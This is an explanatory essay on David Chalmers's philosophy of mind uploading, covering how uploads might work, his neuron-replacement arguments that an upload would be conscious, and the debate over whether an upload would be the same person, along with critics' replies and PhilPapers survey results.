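# David Chalmers on mind uploading and personal identity, from 2010 to Reality+

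## What is mind uploading, and where has Chalmers written about it?

Mind uploading is the hypothetical transfer of a mind from a brain to a computer. In most versions, a machine scans the brain and a computer then runs a simulation of it that thinks and behaves much as the person did. In others, artificial parts replace the brain's own piece by piece. Nobody has done this to a person. Novelists and futurists have discussed it for decades, mostly outside universities. In 2010 David Chalmers, an Australian philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, examined it at length in an academic journal, and he has returned to it several times since. He asks whether a person survives if a computer ends up running a simulation of their brain.

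### Why the question came up

*The Singularity* (Chalmers 2010) is mostly about an "intelligence explosion", in which machines smarter than people design machines smarter still, and so on until the latest ones are as far beyond us as we are beyond mice. Chalmers turns to uploading near the end, when he asks what place humans would have in such a world. He sees four options: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration.

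Chalmers dismisses extinction in a sentence. Under isolation, people live with little or no contact with the machines, perhaps because one side lives in a virtual world. He thinks many would find this unattractive, a kind of cultural and technological isolationism. Under inferiority, people share a world with the machines as lesser beings. This may not be workable, since the machines would almost certainly run enormously faster than we do, and it threatens to make our lives matter less. He allows that inferiority might look better if the machines valued human happiness above all else, but he would still much rather be their peer.

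The remaining option is integration, in which humans become superintelligent themselves, either by enhancing their brains directly or by emulating them on a computer and enhancing the emulation. Chalmers expects that keeping up with nonbiological systems would, in the long run, probably mean giving up the biological core entirely. He argues for integration in only a few paragraphs. A reader could reject that argument and still be interested in what follows, because someone with a failing body and no views about superintelligence has just as much reason to ask whether an upload would be them.

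### How it would work

Chalmers sorts possible uploading procedures by their timing and by what they do to the original brain. Uploading can be gradual, instant, or delayed (the brain is scanned now and the upload is activated later). It can destroy the brain, leave it working, or use records instead of the brain.

Many expect destructive uploading to be the first form of uploading to become feasible. In one technique, serial sectioning, technicians freeze the brain and analyze it layer by layer, recording where the neurons and other relevant components are and how they connect. They then load this information into a computer model. The model must also accurately simulate how neurons behave, because a frozen brain is inactive and their behavior can't be recorded from it.

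The most widely discussed method of gradual uploading is nanotransfer. A tiny device, perhaps a robot, enters the brain and attaches to a single neuron. It learns to simulate the neuron's behavior and maps its connections. Once the simulation is good enough, the device replaces the neuron, possibly leaving the cell's inputs and outputs in place and sending the processing by radio to a computer outside the brain. It then moves on to the next neuron, and the process continues until every neuron has been replaced by an emulation. The person may be awake throughout.

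Nondestructive uploading leaves the original brain working, so two beings result. Nanotransfer might do this in principle, if the devices copied neurons without replacing them. Chalmers describes the "holy grail" as a noninvasive scanner, something like functional magnetic resonance imaging but fine-grained enough to record the activity of individual neurons and synapses. He saw no such technology on the horizon in 2010.

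Reconstructive uploading is the most speculative kind. A builder makes the upload from whatever records of the person exist, such as brain scans, medical data, genetic material, audio and video, the person's writings, and other people's testimony. Using Einstein as his example, Chalmers suggests that because human brains are all built within tight constraints, a superintelligence might reverse-engineer a good deal from limited evidence. With extensive video and detailed brain images, it might get close to a working equivalent of the original.

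Cryonics companies offer to freeze a person's brain shortly after death, which could preserve it until any of these methods is available. Future technicians might revive the brain, which Chalmers compares to waking someone from a long coma, or upload from it without reviving it. Nobody knew in 2010 whether freezing preserves enough information. But people can already buy the service and leave instructions about what to do with their brains, so the philosophy has a practical use for them now.

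In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers answered two critics on how exact an upload would have to be. Arkady Plotnitsky, a scholar of cultural studies, suggested that an exact copy of a human being might require repeating the history of the universe. Chalmers replied that uploading requires only a simulation of the essential parts of the cognitive system. The simulation must match their functioning to within something like ordinary background noise, so that the upload does what the person *might* have done in the circumstances. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield stressed how neurons adapt. Chalmers conceded that a simulation must include the chemical machinery behind that adaptation, but he called the extra detail a difference of degree. As a rough timetable, he thought it more than likely that people could simulate single cells, their connections and their plasticity very well by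 2100. He allowed a further century for any remaining structure in the brain and another for the body and its surroundings.

Actual work is at a much earlier stage. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* presents a map of a male fruit fly's entire brain. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a "digital twin" of the human brain, a model to be trained on data that scientists plan to collect over five years.

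### Two questions, and a twin

Chalmers splits the question "Will I survive uploading?" into two. Would the upload be conscious, meaning that there is something it is like to be it? And would it be the same person as the original? The second question hardly arises if the upload has no experiences. Chalmers thinks a good enough upload would be conscious, and his argument is based on replacing a brain one neuron at a time. But being conscious wouldn't be enough to make the upload the same person as the original, and he uses the example of a twin to show why.

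If Chalmers had a molecule-for-molecule duplicate, the duplicate would be *qualitatively* identical to him, meaning that it would have exactly the same qualities, including the same kinds of conscious states. But it would not be *numerically* identical to him, because there would be two of them. Chalmers would still be alive if only the duplicate were killed, and he would be dead if only he were killed, though the duplicate's survival might be some consolation.

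Chalmers calls a property an organizational invariant if any two systems with the same causal organization must share it. Being a computer is an organizational invariant, for example, but being wet isn't. He argues that consciousness is one too. Being a particular person is not, because he and a twin with the same causal organization would be different people. So an upload could reproduce every causal relation in a brain and still be a different person from the original.

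That is all the example shows. The twin did not come from Chalmers, but an upload would get its memories and character from the original brain through a scan. Some philosophers think a causal link of that sort is what makes a later person the same as an earlier one. Whether they are right depends on what personal identity consists in.

### Theories of identity

Chalmers first describes two extreme views about when a person survives a change. On one, a person survives only as long as exactly the same matter does, so replacing one molecule in the brain ends a life. Perhaps nobody believes this. On the other, having the same sort of conscious states is enough, so it shouldn't matter to Chalmers whether a killer picks him or a twin whose conscious states are like his. Most theorists require some continuity over time but disagree about which kind.

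According to biological theories, a person survives only if a brain or a living organism survives intact. Defenders of these theories tend to be what Chalmers calls pessimists about uploading. They think that the upload is not the same person and that a procedure that destroys the brain is death. According to psychological theories, survival requires the right sort of mental continuity, such as preserved memories and mental states that cause later ones. Defenders of psychological theories tend to be optimists, provided they accept that an upload can be conscious.

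On closest-continuer theories, a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to them, within limits. If uploading destroys the brain, the upload is the closest continuer, so the person survives as the upload, but if the brain is still there, the person is the one with the brain.

Chalmers leans toward a psychological theory of personal identity but is not settled on it. He is "most inclined to be optimistic" about destructive uploading, but says he would hesitate to go through with it.

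Chalmers describes much of his discussion as extending to computers Derek Parfit's treatment of teletransportation in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit's book does not discuss uploading. In teletransportation, a machine destroys a traveler's body and builds a molecule-for-molecule duplicate elsewhere out of new matter. The two cases are closely similar, but a teletransporter preserves a person's physical organization, whereas an upload keeps only the functional organization, in a different material. Someone could therefore be happy to use the teletransporter but refuse to upload, for instance because they doubt that silicon can be conscious.

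### What philosophers think

In 2009 the PhilPapers Survey put thirty questions to professional philosophers, and 931 responded. None of the questions was about uploading, so Chalmers cites the one on teletransportation with new matter. Of all respondents, 38% accepted or leaned toward calling it survival and 31% toward calling it death. The answers varied a great deal with the theory of identity a respondent favored. (The further-fact view, in the last row, is that all the physical and mental facts about people at each moment can leave it open who survives.)

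| View of personal identity | Share holding it | Teletransportation is survival | Teletransportation is death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological | 34% | 67% | 22% |
| Biological | 17% | 12% | 70% |
| Further-fact | 12% | 33% | 47% |

The pattern fits what Chalmers would predict, but it is weaker than the theories might suggest, since more than a fifth of those who favored a psychological view of personal identity still called uploading death.

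*The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, by Bourget and Chalmers, did include a question about uploading. The paper reports the views of 1,785 philosophers, from a target group of 7,685, on a hundred questions. On having one's brain replaced by a digital emulation, 27.5% accepted or leaned toward survival, 54.2% accepted or leaned toward death, and 18.4% gave another answer. Only about a thousand people answered, because this was one of sixty extra questions. Each respondent had to take ten of these, selected at random, and could volunteer for the others. Volunteering doesn't seem to have distorted the result much. Among those who were assigned the question at random, 24.7% chose survival and 51.7% chose death, as percentages of a total that includes people who skipped it.

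Philosophers are more pessimistic about uploading than about teletransportation, for which 35.2% favored survival and 40.1% favored death in 2020. The 2020 survey reached a much broader group than the 2009 one, so the change from the earlier 38% and 31% doesn't show that the profession turned against teletransportation. Across comparable departments, Bourget and Chalmers found that support for survival was about 36% in both years (slightly below the 2009 figure Chalmers had cited), while support for death rose from 31% to 34%.

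The uploading result has a more awkward limitation, because the survey combined Chalmers's two questions into one. A respondent might answer "death" because they thought the upload would have no experiences, or because they thought it would be conscious but a different person. The correlations suggest that both doubts influenced answers. People who considered uploading a form of survival were more likely to hold a psychological theory of identity and to think that AI systems could be conscious, with a correlation of 0.36 in each case. Their view of uploading correlated much more strongly, at 0.65, with considering teletransportation a form of survival.

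### The texts

Chalmers has set out his view of uploading in four places. The 2010 paper, which began with an invitation to speak at the 2009 Singularity Summit in New York, runs to 59 pages in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, and roughly the last third is about uploading. The journal then published 26 responses, and his 2012 reply addresses those that engaged with him most directly. By Chalmers's count, only three of the 26 were mainly about personal identity: one by the psychologist Susan Blackmore, one by the philosophers Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider, and one by the philosopher Barry Dainton. He published a book chapter on uploading in 2014 and returned to the subject in 2022 in *Reality+*, a book about virtual worlds for a general audience.

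The chapter *Mind Uploading: A Philosophical Analysis* (2014) is an excerpt from the 2010 paper, as Chalmers says in a note at the top. The wording is nearly identical throughout, apart from small changes such as "a future of artificial intelligence" where the paper had "a post-singularity world". The chapter contains no new argument, so it isn't evidence that his view developed between 2010 and 2014.

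The chapter omits the paper's four options for humanity, which is no great loss. More importantly, it omits a worry about reconstructive uploading that returns to the case of the twin. If a builder reconstructs Chalmers from records, the result is in effect a reconstruction of his twin as well, and the twin isn't Chalmers. The result looks more like a new twin waking up. A defender of reconstruction can reply that the records came from Chalmers's brain, not the twin's. But if the two sets of scans are exactly alike, Chalmers finds it hard to see how using one set rather than the other could produce a different person. Without this passage, the chapter is noticeably more favorable to reconstruction than the paper.

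The largest cut is the discussion of whether there is any deep fact about survival. In the paper, Chalmers weighs the further-fact view against a deflationary view, on which there are various kinds of continuity between a person now and a person later but no deeper fact. He can't decide between the two, and his conclusions about destructive and reconstructive uploading depend on which is true. He had said in a footnote that readers who dislike abstract philosophy could skip this part, which may be why it was cut.

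In both texts Chalmers says he is unsure of the psychological theory "for reasons I will elaborate later". He gives those reasons at length in the paper, but not in the chapter. The chapter also reduces the paper's closing section, which set out what follows on each view, to the remark that gradual uploading is the safest kind. Someone who reads only the chapter gets the arguments for and against with little conclusion, and misses about half of his position on identity.

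## Would an uploaded mind be conscious?

Chalmers takes up consciousness before identity. If only an unconscious upload remained of him, he writes, then arguably he would not exist at all, or would have at best "a sort of zombified existence". (A zombie, in philosophy, is a being that functions like a person but has no experiences.)

The question is hard because nobody knows why brain processes produce experience. Neuroscientists are finding out which kinds of brain activity accompany consciousness, but they mostly take its existence for granted, and no theory of which systems are conscious is close to being widely accepted. Knowing all the physical facts about a system doesn't seem to be enough to settle what it experiences. Chalmers borrows an example from the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary, a neuroscientist in a black-and-white room, knows everything about the physical processes behind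 color vision but doesn't know what it is like to see red. Similarly, we could learn how a mouse behaves and that it is alive from a complete physical description, but apparently not what it is like to be a mouse, or whether it is like anything. We have no "consciousness meter" to use on an upload, and asking it wouldn't help much, since an accurate simulation of a person would say it was conscious whether or not it was.

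### Why a dualist can expect conscious machines

Chalmers is a property dualist, which means he thinks consciousness involves fundamental properties of nature over and above the physical ones. Some people find it strange that a dualist would expect a computer to be conscious. Chalmers answers that they are confusing the question of which physical systems are conscious with the question of whether consciousness is itself physical. On the first question, biological theorists think that no nonbiological system can be conscious, while functionalists think that any system with the right causal structure is, whatever its material. A dualist can believe that laws of nature connect physical systems with experiences, and dualism doesn't require those laws to be specific to neurons.

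The materialist philosopher Daniel Dennett liked the replacement arguments described below, and wondered why they hadn't persuaded Chalmers that there is no gap between physical processes and consciousness. Chalmers replied that the arguments only put brains and machines on a par. If a brain is conscious, so is a machine with the same organization. Someone who thinks that neurons leave experience unexplained will think the same of chips, or as he put it, "epistemic gap in, epistemic gap out". That seems right, since parity between two things doesn't explain either of them. Dennett also offered seven psychological diagnoses of Chalmers's dualism, including faith and fame. Chalmers called these hopeless and pointed out that the futurist Ray Kurzweil holds the same combination of views.

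Chalmers first gives a modest reason for siding with the functionalists, then a main argument that is meant to be stronger. The first reason is that we have no idea how either silicon or neurons could be conscious, and he knows of no principled difference between them that would favor neurons. He concludes that we should assume by default that both can be conscious. A biological theorist could fairly answer that we already know brains are conscious but don't know that about chips.

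### Replacing the neurons

Chalmers gave the full argument in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), fifteen years before he applied it to uploading. ("Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red.) The argument depends on functional organization, the pattern of cause and effect among a system's parts. A description of this organization lists the parts, the states each part can be in, and how each part's next state depends on the previous states of all the parts and on outside inputs. It also includes how the system's outputs depend on those states, but not what the parts are made of. Two systems are functional isomorphs if they share this organization in enough detail to determine all their behavioral dispositions and are in corresponding states at the time. Without the last condition, a person's sleeping twin would count as an isomorph.

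Chalmers assumes that a brain could have an isomorph made of silicon. He supposes that this isomorph, which he calls Robot, has no experiences, and imagines a series of systems between himself and Robot. In the first, a chip replaces one neuron. It converts the incoming electrical and chemical signals into digital form, computes what the neuron would have done, and converts the result back. In the next, a second chip replaces a neighboring neuron, and the two chips connect directly. By the end of the series, there are only chips. Every system behaves just as Chalmers would, because each chip does what the neuron it replaced did. Since Chalmers is conscious and Robot is supposed not to be, consciousness must either vanish suddenly at some point in the series or fade out gradually.

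If consciousness vanished when one component of the brain was replaced, that component could instead be replaced in ten smaller pieces, one after another. Consciousness would then either fade over the ten replacements or vanish at one of them, and that piece could be divided again. Repeating this would lead either to fading or to a whole field of experience that depends on a single neuron, or even a few molecules. Chalmers thinks a law of nature with a jump like that would be unlike any we know. Small changes in nature sometimes have large effects, but there are always intermediate cases with effects of intermediate size.

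The remaining possibility is that consciousness fades gradually along the series. Chalmers asks us to imagine Joe, who is about halfway along and is watching a basketball game. Joe experiences tepid pink where Chalmers would see bright red and yellow uniforms, and a distant rumble where Chalmers would hear a roaring crowd. But Joe exclaims about the vivid uniforms and may even complain about the noise. He is conscious and reasons as well as anyone, yet he is wrong about nearly everything he is experiencing and has no way of finding out. In ordinary cases of fading, such as falling asleep, people's functioning fades too. Chalmers thinks it much more plausible that Joe's experiences, and Robot's, are as rich as his own.

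Searle suggested that a patient like Joe, whose neurons are being replaced, might instead realize that he was going blind and want to cry out, only to hear his own voice calmly report a red object. This patient is right about his experience but has lost control of his behavior. Chalmers replies that nothing in the system could underlie the patient's horror. The remaining neurons are doing what they always did, and presumably nobody thinks that the chips are supporting his new belief that he is going blind. Unless beliefs can be independent of anything happening in the brain, the patient can't have acquired one.

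Other critics mention people with blindness denial, who insist they can see. Chalmers answers that these patients' reasoning is impaired and Joe's isn't. He also denies relying on the kind of slippery-slope argument that "proves" a single grain of sand is a heap. He accepts that there could be a continuum between conscious and unconscious systems, but argues that the people in the middle of this particular one would be implausible.

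This whole argument is about plausibility, since Chalmers grants that fading qualia are logically possible. In the 2010 paper he also predicts that once people have friends and relatives with partly artificial brains who behave normally, few will seriously doubt that they are conscious. He is probably right, but this lack of doubt wouldn't be evidence of consciousness, because the friends and relatives would behave the same way if their experiences had faded.

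### Dancing qualia

If the fading argument works, Robot is conscious, but it might still see blue where Chalmers sees red. The systems in between could then see intermediate colors without being wrong about how vivid or varied their experiences were. The case of Joe doesn't rule this out, so Chalmers needs a second argument.

In the series of systems, chips replace 10% of the brain, then 20%, and so on. Red and blue are too different for ten unnoticeable steps to lead from one to the other, so two neighboring systems must have noticeably different experiences, although their brains differ in only a tenth of their makeup. For simplicity, one neighbor is Chalmers, who sees red, and the other sees blue. Someone copies the silicon circuit that makes the difference, installs the copy in Chalmers's head as a backup, and adds a switch that transfers control from the neural circuit to the silicon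 one. Flipping the switch turns the apple on his desk from red to blue in his experience, and flipping it back turns the apple red again. The colors "dance" in front of him, but his functional organization stays the same, so he doesn't flinch, say anything or even lose his train of thought.

Chalmers finds an unnoticed change of this kind much harder to accept than fading, because it is sudden and he could be giving the apple his full attention. He also points out that the molecules in our brains change constantly without affecting how the brain functions. If experience depended on such details, our own qualia might be dancing right now. We dismiss that idea because we think we would notice, but anyone who accepts that qualia can dance unnoticed can't give that reason.

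The argument doesn't rule out differences too slight to notice, or changes at the edge of vision that the person isn't attending to. It also doesn't work if too much of the brain is replaced at once. If the switch controlled half the brain, flipping it might create a new person, who would have no reason to notice a change. Chalmers thinks these gaps are real but give an opponent little support, since it would be odd if experience depended on what the brain is made of only in such marginal cases.

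Chalmers concludes that consciousness is an organizational invariant, like being a computer and unlike being wet. A simulated storm isn't wet, but a good enough simulation of a brain should have the same sort of experiences as the brain. He considers this a law of nature rather than a logical truth, which makes it compatible with his dualism. He accepts that water pipes would be conscious if they had the organization of a brain, and that the population of China would be too if its members played the roles of neurons, an example Ned Block had used against functionalism. Chalmers replies that a hundred billion neurons do produce a mind, even though that is just as counterintuitive.

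### The argument in *Reality+*

In Chapter 15, Chalmers asks whether there can be consciousness in a digital world. As FARSIGHT's *On Consciousness in Silicon Systems* recounts, he discusses the *Star Trek* episode in which a court must decide whether the android Data is sentient. He then narrows the question to a perfect simulation of a brain such as his own, for two reasons given in a passage that the philosopher Godfrey-Smith (2023) quotes at length in *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy*. First, if one digital system is conscious, there is no general reason why others can't be. Second, he doesn't need a complete theory of consciousness if he starts with a brain, a case he knows to be conscious. He supposes that the simulation covers every neuron and glial cell perfectly, and even blood flow, before simplifying to neurons alone.

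The replacement argument comes next, with the same options and verdict as in 1995, judging by the summary in SelfAwarePatterns' *Can consciousness be simulated?* (2022). The blogger, a functionalist, wonders what Chalmers would say about someone who gradually received implants that performed the functions of whole damaged brain regions but worked differently inside. The principle of organizational invariance doesn't cover that person, since it applies only to systems that match the brain in fine detail. It also wouldn't cover many artificial minds that aren't uploads.

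Chalmers told FARSIGHT that once a silicon brain is conscious, it is a very small step to a simulated one. Integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, implies that the step is large. It identifies consciousness with a certain kind of integrated causal structure in the physical system itself, so two systems could behave identically though only one was conscious. According to the theory, conventional computers have too little of this structure, whatever program they run, but a machine with brainlike circuits might have enough. A defender of the theory could therefore accept that a brain made of chips is conscious but deny that a conventional computer simulating that brain is conscious.

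The best answer is a variation on the replacement argument that Chalmers described in 1995. A tiny person replaces each neuron and does its job. These workers then gradually double up, keeping written records of the state of each part, until one of them does everything, which is close to how a conventional computer runs a simulation. If experience disappears along the way, it must again either vanish suddenly or fade gradually, without any change in the system's behavior. A defender of integrated information theory has to accept one of these outcomes, but may be willing to, since the theory already separates consciousness from behavior.

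### Could artificial parts do the job?

An opponent can deny that a brain could have an artificial isomorph, or can accept the isomorph and deny that it must be conscious. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) sort objections to digital consciousness partly by level (what a system computes, the algorithm it uses, or its physical makeup) and partly by force. The weakest objections hold that consciousness depends on something besides computation, which a digital system might still have. Stronger ones hold that the right structure would be very hard, or impossible, to realize digitally. Roughly speaking, the stronger objections threaten Chalmers's premise that isomorphs are possible, and the weaker ones threaten his inference that they would be conscious.

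In *Mind uploading: a philosophical counter-analysis* (2014), which appeared in the same volume as Chalmers's chapter, Massimo Pigliucci objects to Chalmers's reliance on a computational theory of mind. If Pigliucci means that a computer couldn't reproduce what neurons do, he is disputing a premise that Chalmers admits he is assuming. Chalmers can add that organizational invariance would still be true if neurons did something uncomputable, because there would be no digital isomorphs for it to apply to. But then it would give no reason to think that a digital upload would be conscious. If Pigliucci means that computation wouldn't be enough for consciousness, he is disputing the inference, which Chalmers defends with the replacement argument.

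Godfrey-Smith attacks the premise in more detail. He thinks the idea of a "perfect" simulation is confused, because it's unclear how exact the timing must be. He counts even a one-millisecond difference as a difference in function, though a tiny one. He also bets that consciousness depends on large-scale electrical oscillations in the brain as well as on the firing of individual neurons. The oscillations and the firing affect each other. Replacement parts made of something else would slightly change both, and this would change behavior, "First a little, then a lot." If behavior changes, we have no reason to think that experience stays the same. He adds that a computer that calculates the oscillations only represents them and doesn't contain them.

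In *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, Chalmers (2024) replies, as he had to Plotnitsky, that a simulation need only be as exact as the brain's own noise allows, since any neuron might have fired a femtosecond later than it did. The replacement argument needs only humanlike behavior without huge anomalies, such as people reporting that their experiences are fading. He also says that the parts of a computer really affect one another, so a simulation can reproduce the structure of the oscillations, not just describe it. He thinks the real disagreement is about which level of detail matters to consciousness.

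The point about noise holds for small errors, since a difference of a millisecond isn't enough to leave room for a belief that one is going blind. But it helps only if the errors stay small once every neuron has been replaced, and Godfrey-Smith doubts that they would. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Simulation Scenarios*, replies that he had been criticizing perfect simulation as a reason for believing that the mind doesn't depend on its material, and that this criticism stands. He gives a 10% probability to the view that simulation can produce roughly humanlike experience. Chalmers hopes that neuron replacement in the coming decades will provide evidence. Researchers could then observe whether people with artificial neurons behave normally, but they would find it harder to tell whether those people were right about their experiences.

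### Would we have to believe Joe?

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel accepts that functional isomorphs are possible but questions what Chalmers infers from them. In *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge* (2010), he considers a case in which the front of the brain receives exactly the same signal before and after the switch. It doesn't seem absurd to him that introspection would then miss a real change in experience. Chalmers can repeat that if this were possible, our own qualia might be dancing. That is an unwelcome consequence of the objection, but if introspection depends only on the signals that reach it, we should expect it to miss the change.

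In 2024 Schwitzgebel raised a more general problem for the fading argument. The argument is aimed at people who don't trust Robot when it says it is conscious, since anyone who did wouldn't need the argument. But Joe says the same things as Robot, and for the same functional reasons, so Schwitzgebel asks why people who distrust Robot should trust Joe.

The answer suggested in Chalmers's 1995 paper is that Joe is conscious. If Robot has no experiences, then in a sense nobody is there to be mistaken, whereas conscious, rational beings are generally right about their experiences. But every such being we know of has an ordinary brain. Whether the rule still holds when half the brain is silicon is close to the question in dispute, and this seems to be the most serious objection to the inference. Schwitzgebel finds the arguments on the other side no more convincing. In *AI and Consciousness*, he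 surveys the best-known general arguments for and against conscious AI in the near term and concludes that none of them establishes much.

In *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Mogensen points out that organizational invariance could be true even if the laws of nature allowed no conscious system without neurons, since the right organization might be impossible in any other material. His own objection to the argument relies on the assumptions that the boundary of consciousness is vague and that the neural activity behind consciousness works as a whole. Replacing the neurons might then never produce someone like Joe, who definitely has dim experiences but believes they are vivid. Instead, there might be a period during the replacement when there is no fact about whether anyone is having experiences.

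Chalmers could adapt his reply to a related suggestion by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who proposed that the quantity of consciousness might shrink while its quality stayed the same. Chalmers replied that the amount of information in the experience must still either fall gradually, which is fading, or drop to zero, which is sudden disappearance. Against Mogensen, he could likewise say that a vague boundary only blurs the moment at which a rich experience disappears. But Chalmers argued against sudden disappearance because it would need a sharp break at an arbitrary point, and a vague boundary has no such point.

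## Would the upload be the same person as the original?

Even if a good upload would be conscious, it might be a new person who only seems to remember the original's life. Chalmers gives one argument that the upload would be the same person as the original and another that it wouldn't, both adapted from older arguments about teletransportation. He finds each strongly suggestive, though they can't both be sound.

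### BioDave and DigiDave

Suppose that yesterday a machine scanned Dave's brain and started an upload without harming the original. There are now two conscious beings, whom Chalmers calls BioDave and DigiDave. BioDave will naturally think that he is the original and that DigiDave is at best a copy. It also seems natural that BioDave should keep Dave's possessions and friends. DigiDave presumably has some rights, but not those, and the obvious explanation is that BioDave is Dave and DigiDave isn't. The pessimist then argues:

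1. If the brain survives the scan, DigiDave is not Dave.
2. If DigiDave is not Dave when the brain survives, he is not Dave when the scan destroys it.
3. So if the scan destroys the brain, DigiDave is not Dave.

The second premise is plausible because the data and the computer are the same in both cases. It would be odd if destroying one thing could turn another thing into Dave.

An optimist who holds a closest-continuer theory rejects the second premise, since on that theory DigiDave is Dave only if there is no BioDave. The drawback is that DigiDave's identity then depends on something outside him. Two uploads could be exactly alike and come from exactly similar scans, yet one would be Dave and the other a new person, because the original brain was destroyed in the first case and survived in the second. Chalmers notes that some people will find this unacceptable.

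Another optimist might reject the first premise and insist that DigiDave is Dave even when the brain survives. But BioDave has at least as good a claim to be Dave. If both are Dave, then BioDave and DigiDave are the same person, which is hard to believe once their lives have diverged and, for example, BioDave is eating lunch while DigiDave explores a virtual beach.

The remaining reply treats the case as fission. In the standard example, surgeons move the two hemispheres of a brain into separate bodies, where both work well and keep much of the original person's psychology. Parfit held that the original person is identical to neither resulting person but stands in a special relation to both, and that this relation matters more than identity. Chalmers suggests calling this relation survival. An optimist can then accept that DigiDave isn't identical to Dave without considering this bad news,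 because Dave survives as both DigiDave and BioDave.

Chalmers considers this the optimist's best reply. It avoids the problems with the other two, since Dave survives as DigiDave whatever happens to the brain, and BioDave and DigiDave don't have to be one person. But if Dave survives equally as both, it is hard to see why only BioDave should keep the house. As Goldwater (2021) points out in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, the reply also won't satisfy anyone who still thinks that identity is what matters. Before the scan, Dave can take comfort in the prospect of surviving as DigiDave. But if someone comes to destroy BioDave's brain an hour after the scan, BioDave can't take the same comfort, because DigiDave is by then another branch and not BioDave's own future.

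### One percent a month

The optimist's argument starts with gradual uploading. Each month, a silicon circuit replaces 1% of Dave's original brain and does the same work, so after 100 months none of the biological brain is left. Chalmers assumes that replacement preserves consciousness, so Dave has the same sort of experiences throughout. He calls the system Dave1 after one month, Dave2 after two, and so on. Dave1 is surely Dave, since changing 1% of a brain hardly seems enough to change whose brain it is. For the same reason, Dave2 is Dave1, and each later Dave is identical to the one before. If a is b and b is c, then a is c, so Dave100 is Dave.

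A pessimist who rejects this has to say that Dave stopped existing in some particular month. But surgeons could replace that month's portion of his brain one neuron at a time, and then replacing a single neuron would be enough to kill him. If so, ordinary neuron death might be killing all of us without our knowing it.

The argument resembles the one about removing grains from a heap of sand, so a pessimist could say instead that survival comes in degrees. On this view, each Dave survives almost completely as the next, so no single step kills him, but the losses build up until most of him is gone. Suppose, using invented numbers that are not Chalmers's, that 99% of Dave survives each step. About 98% (0.99 × 0.99) is left after two steps, and about 37% (0.99 to the power of 100) after 100 steps. Making the steps smaller but more numerous wouldn't necessarily help, because 10,000 steps that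 each preserve 99.99% also leave about 37%.

Chalmers finds it counterintuitive that survival could come in degrees. More importantly, he sees no reason to think that Dave is slowly dying rather than carrying on. The calculation doesn't provide one, because it starts from the assumption that each step reduces the degree to which Dave survives. Our bodies also replace the matter in our brains over the years, and a pessimist has to explain why that isn't slowly killing us too. A biological theorist could answer that the new matter becomes part of living cells and a chip doesn't, but this answer relies on the biological theory instead of supporting it.

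Chalmers concludes that Dave very plausibly survives, or at least survives as well as any of us do over many years. He expects most people to agree if gradual uploading happens, because their uploaded friends will say that they are still here. But uploads would say this whether or not it was true, just as they would say they were conscious either way.

Chalmers makes the best case that a person survives gradual uploading by supposing that Dave, the person being uploaded, is conscious the whole time. Replacing a neuron, or a small group of them, won't interrupt his consciousness. If his consciousness is continuous from moment to moment, it is continuous throughout the process, and so forms a single stream. If there is a single stream, the original person survives. Chalmers thinks it would be uncomfortable to deny any of these steps.

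The second step is safer than the reasoning about heaps, because a line with no gap between any neighboring parts has no gaps at all. More depends on the last step, which infers who someone is from a fact about experience. The argument also gives only a sufficient condition for survival. People presumably survive dreamless sleep, so a break in the stream of consciousness wouldn't prove that an upload was somebody else.

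### From years to an instant

Chalmers then speeds the process up. If Dave survives uploading over years, it is hard to see why he wouldn't survive it over hours, minutes or seconds. At the limit, circuits replace the whole brain at once. If this instant uploading is no different in principle from uploading over a few seconds, Dave survives it too.

Chalmers admits that if gradual uploading is fast enough, it replaces such large chunks of the brain from moment to moment that continuity of consciousness is less secure. According to Wiley and Koene's *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy* (2016), uploading a brain in 100 days means replacing 10,000 neurons every second, and uploading it in one day means replacing a million every second. Even at the higher rate, only about one neuron in 860,000 is replaced during any tenth of a second, whereas a one-second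 procedure would replace a tenth of the brain in that time. So the case for an unbroken stream of consciousness seems nearly as good for a one-day upload as for one that takes a decade, and becomes doubtful only when the procedure takes seconds.

A pessimist can accept that Dave survives gradual uploading but deny that he survives the instant kind, because the intermediate stages preserve his identity from one system to the next. Chalmers considers this the pessimist's best reply. It fits a common view of the ship of Theseus, that replacing the planks one by one over years, or even within minutes, leaves the same ship, while building a duplicate from scratch arguably creates a new one. Chalmers doubts that the comparison tells us much about people, because the question about the ship may be partly about how we use words, and the question of whether a person will survive seems deeper. His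 doubt removes some of the reply's support but doesn't show that intermediate stages are unimportant for people.

Chalmers is more confident about gradual uploading than about instant uploading, and says he would happily choose it over life in an increasingly slow biological body. He thinks a person could reasonably be said to survive even a complete redesign of their mind, if it happened one component at a time and each stage was psychologically continuous with the last.

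### Getting from the brain to the computer

Goldwater objects that gradual uploading isn't uploading. Uploading a file creates a copy of its information somewhere else, but gradually replacing the parts of a brain doesn't send anything anywhere, just as gradually replacing the parts of a sheet of paper doesn't fax it. Goldwater concludes that gradual and instant uploading have only a name in common, so surviving one is no reason to expect to survive the other.

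This doesn't damage the speeding-up argument as much as Goldwater suggests. Each case in the series, including the instant one, can be a case of replacing parts, whatever we call it. The processing doesn't have to stay inside the skull either, since in one version of nanotransfer it moves by radio to an outside computer. But Goldwater is right that replacing a brain's parts, even all at once, differs from scanning the brain and building something new from the data, which is how DigiDave was made. An optimist needs a further argument to connect the two.

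Corabi and Schneider think that a person couldn't move from a biological body to an upload in this way, because objects don't jump from one place to another without passing through the places in between. Dave, for example, might be in Australia in a biological body at one moment and in the United States as an upload the next. Chalmers replied in 2012 that some objects do jump like this. Yale moved to New Haven in the 1710s, and he imagines that this happened by decree, so that the university was in one town and then immediately in another. It could even have been in both towns for a while, or in neither. Electronic databases can jump in the same way.

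Corabi and Schneider intend their argument to work for materialists, who don't regard people as fundamental entities, so it would help little to answer that people are fundamental and universities aren't. And if people are nonphysical selves, there is little reason to expect them to move as physical objects do. A better answer would be that a university is an institution and a database is information, whereas a brain is a lump of matter. Chalmers's examples show that some things can jump, but not that people are more like databases than like brains.

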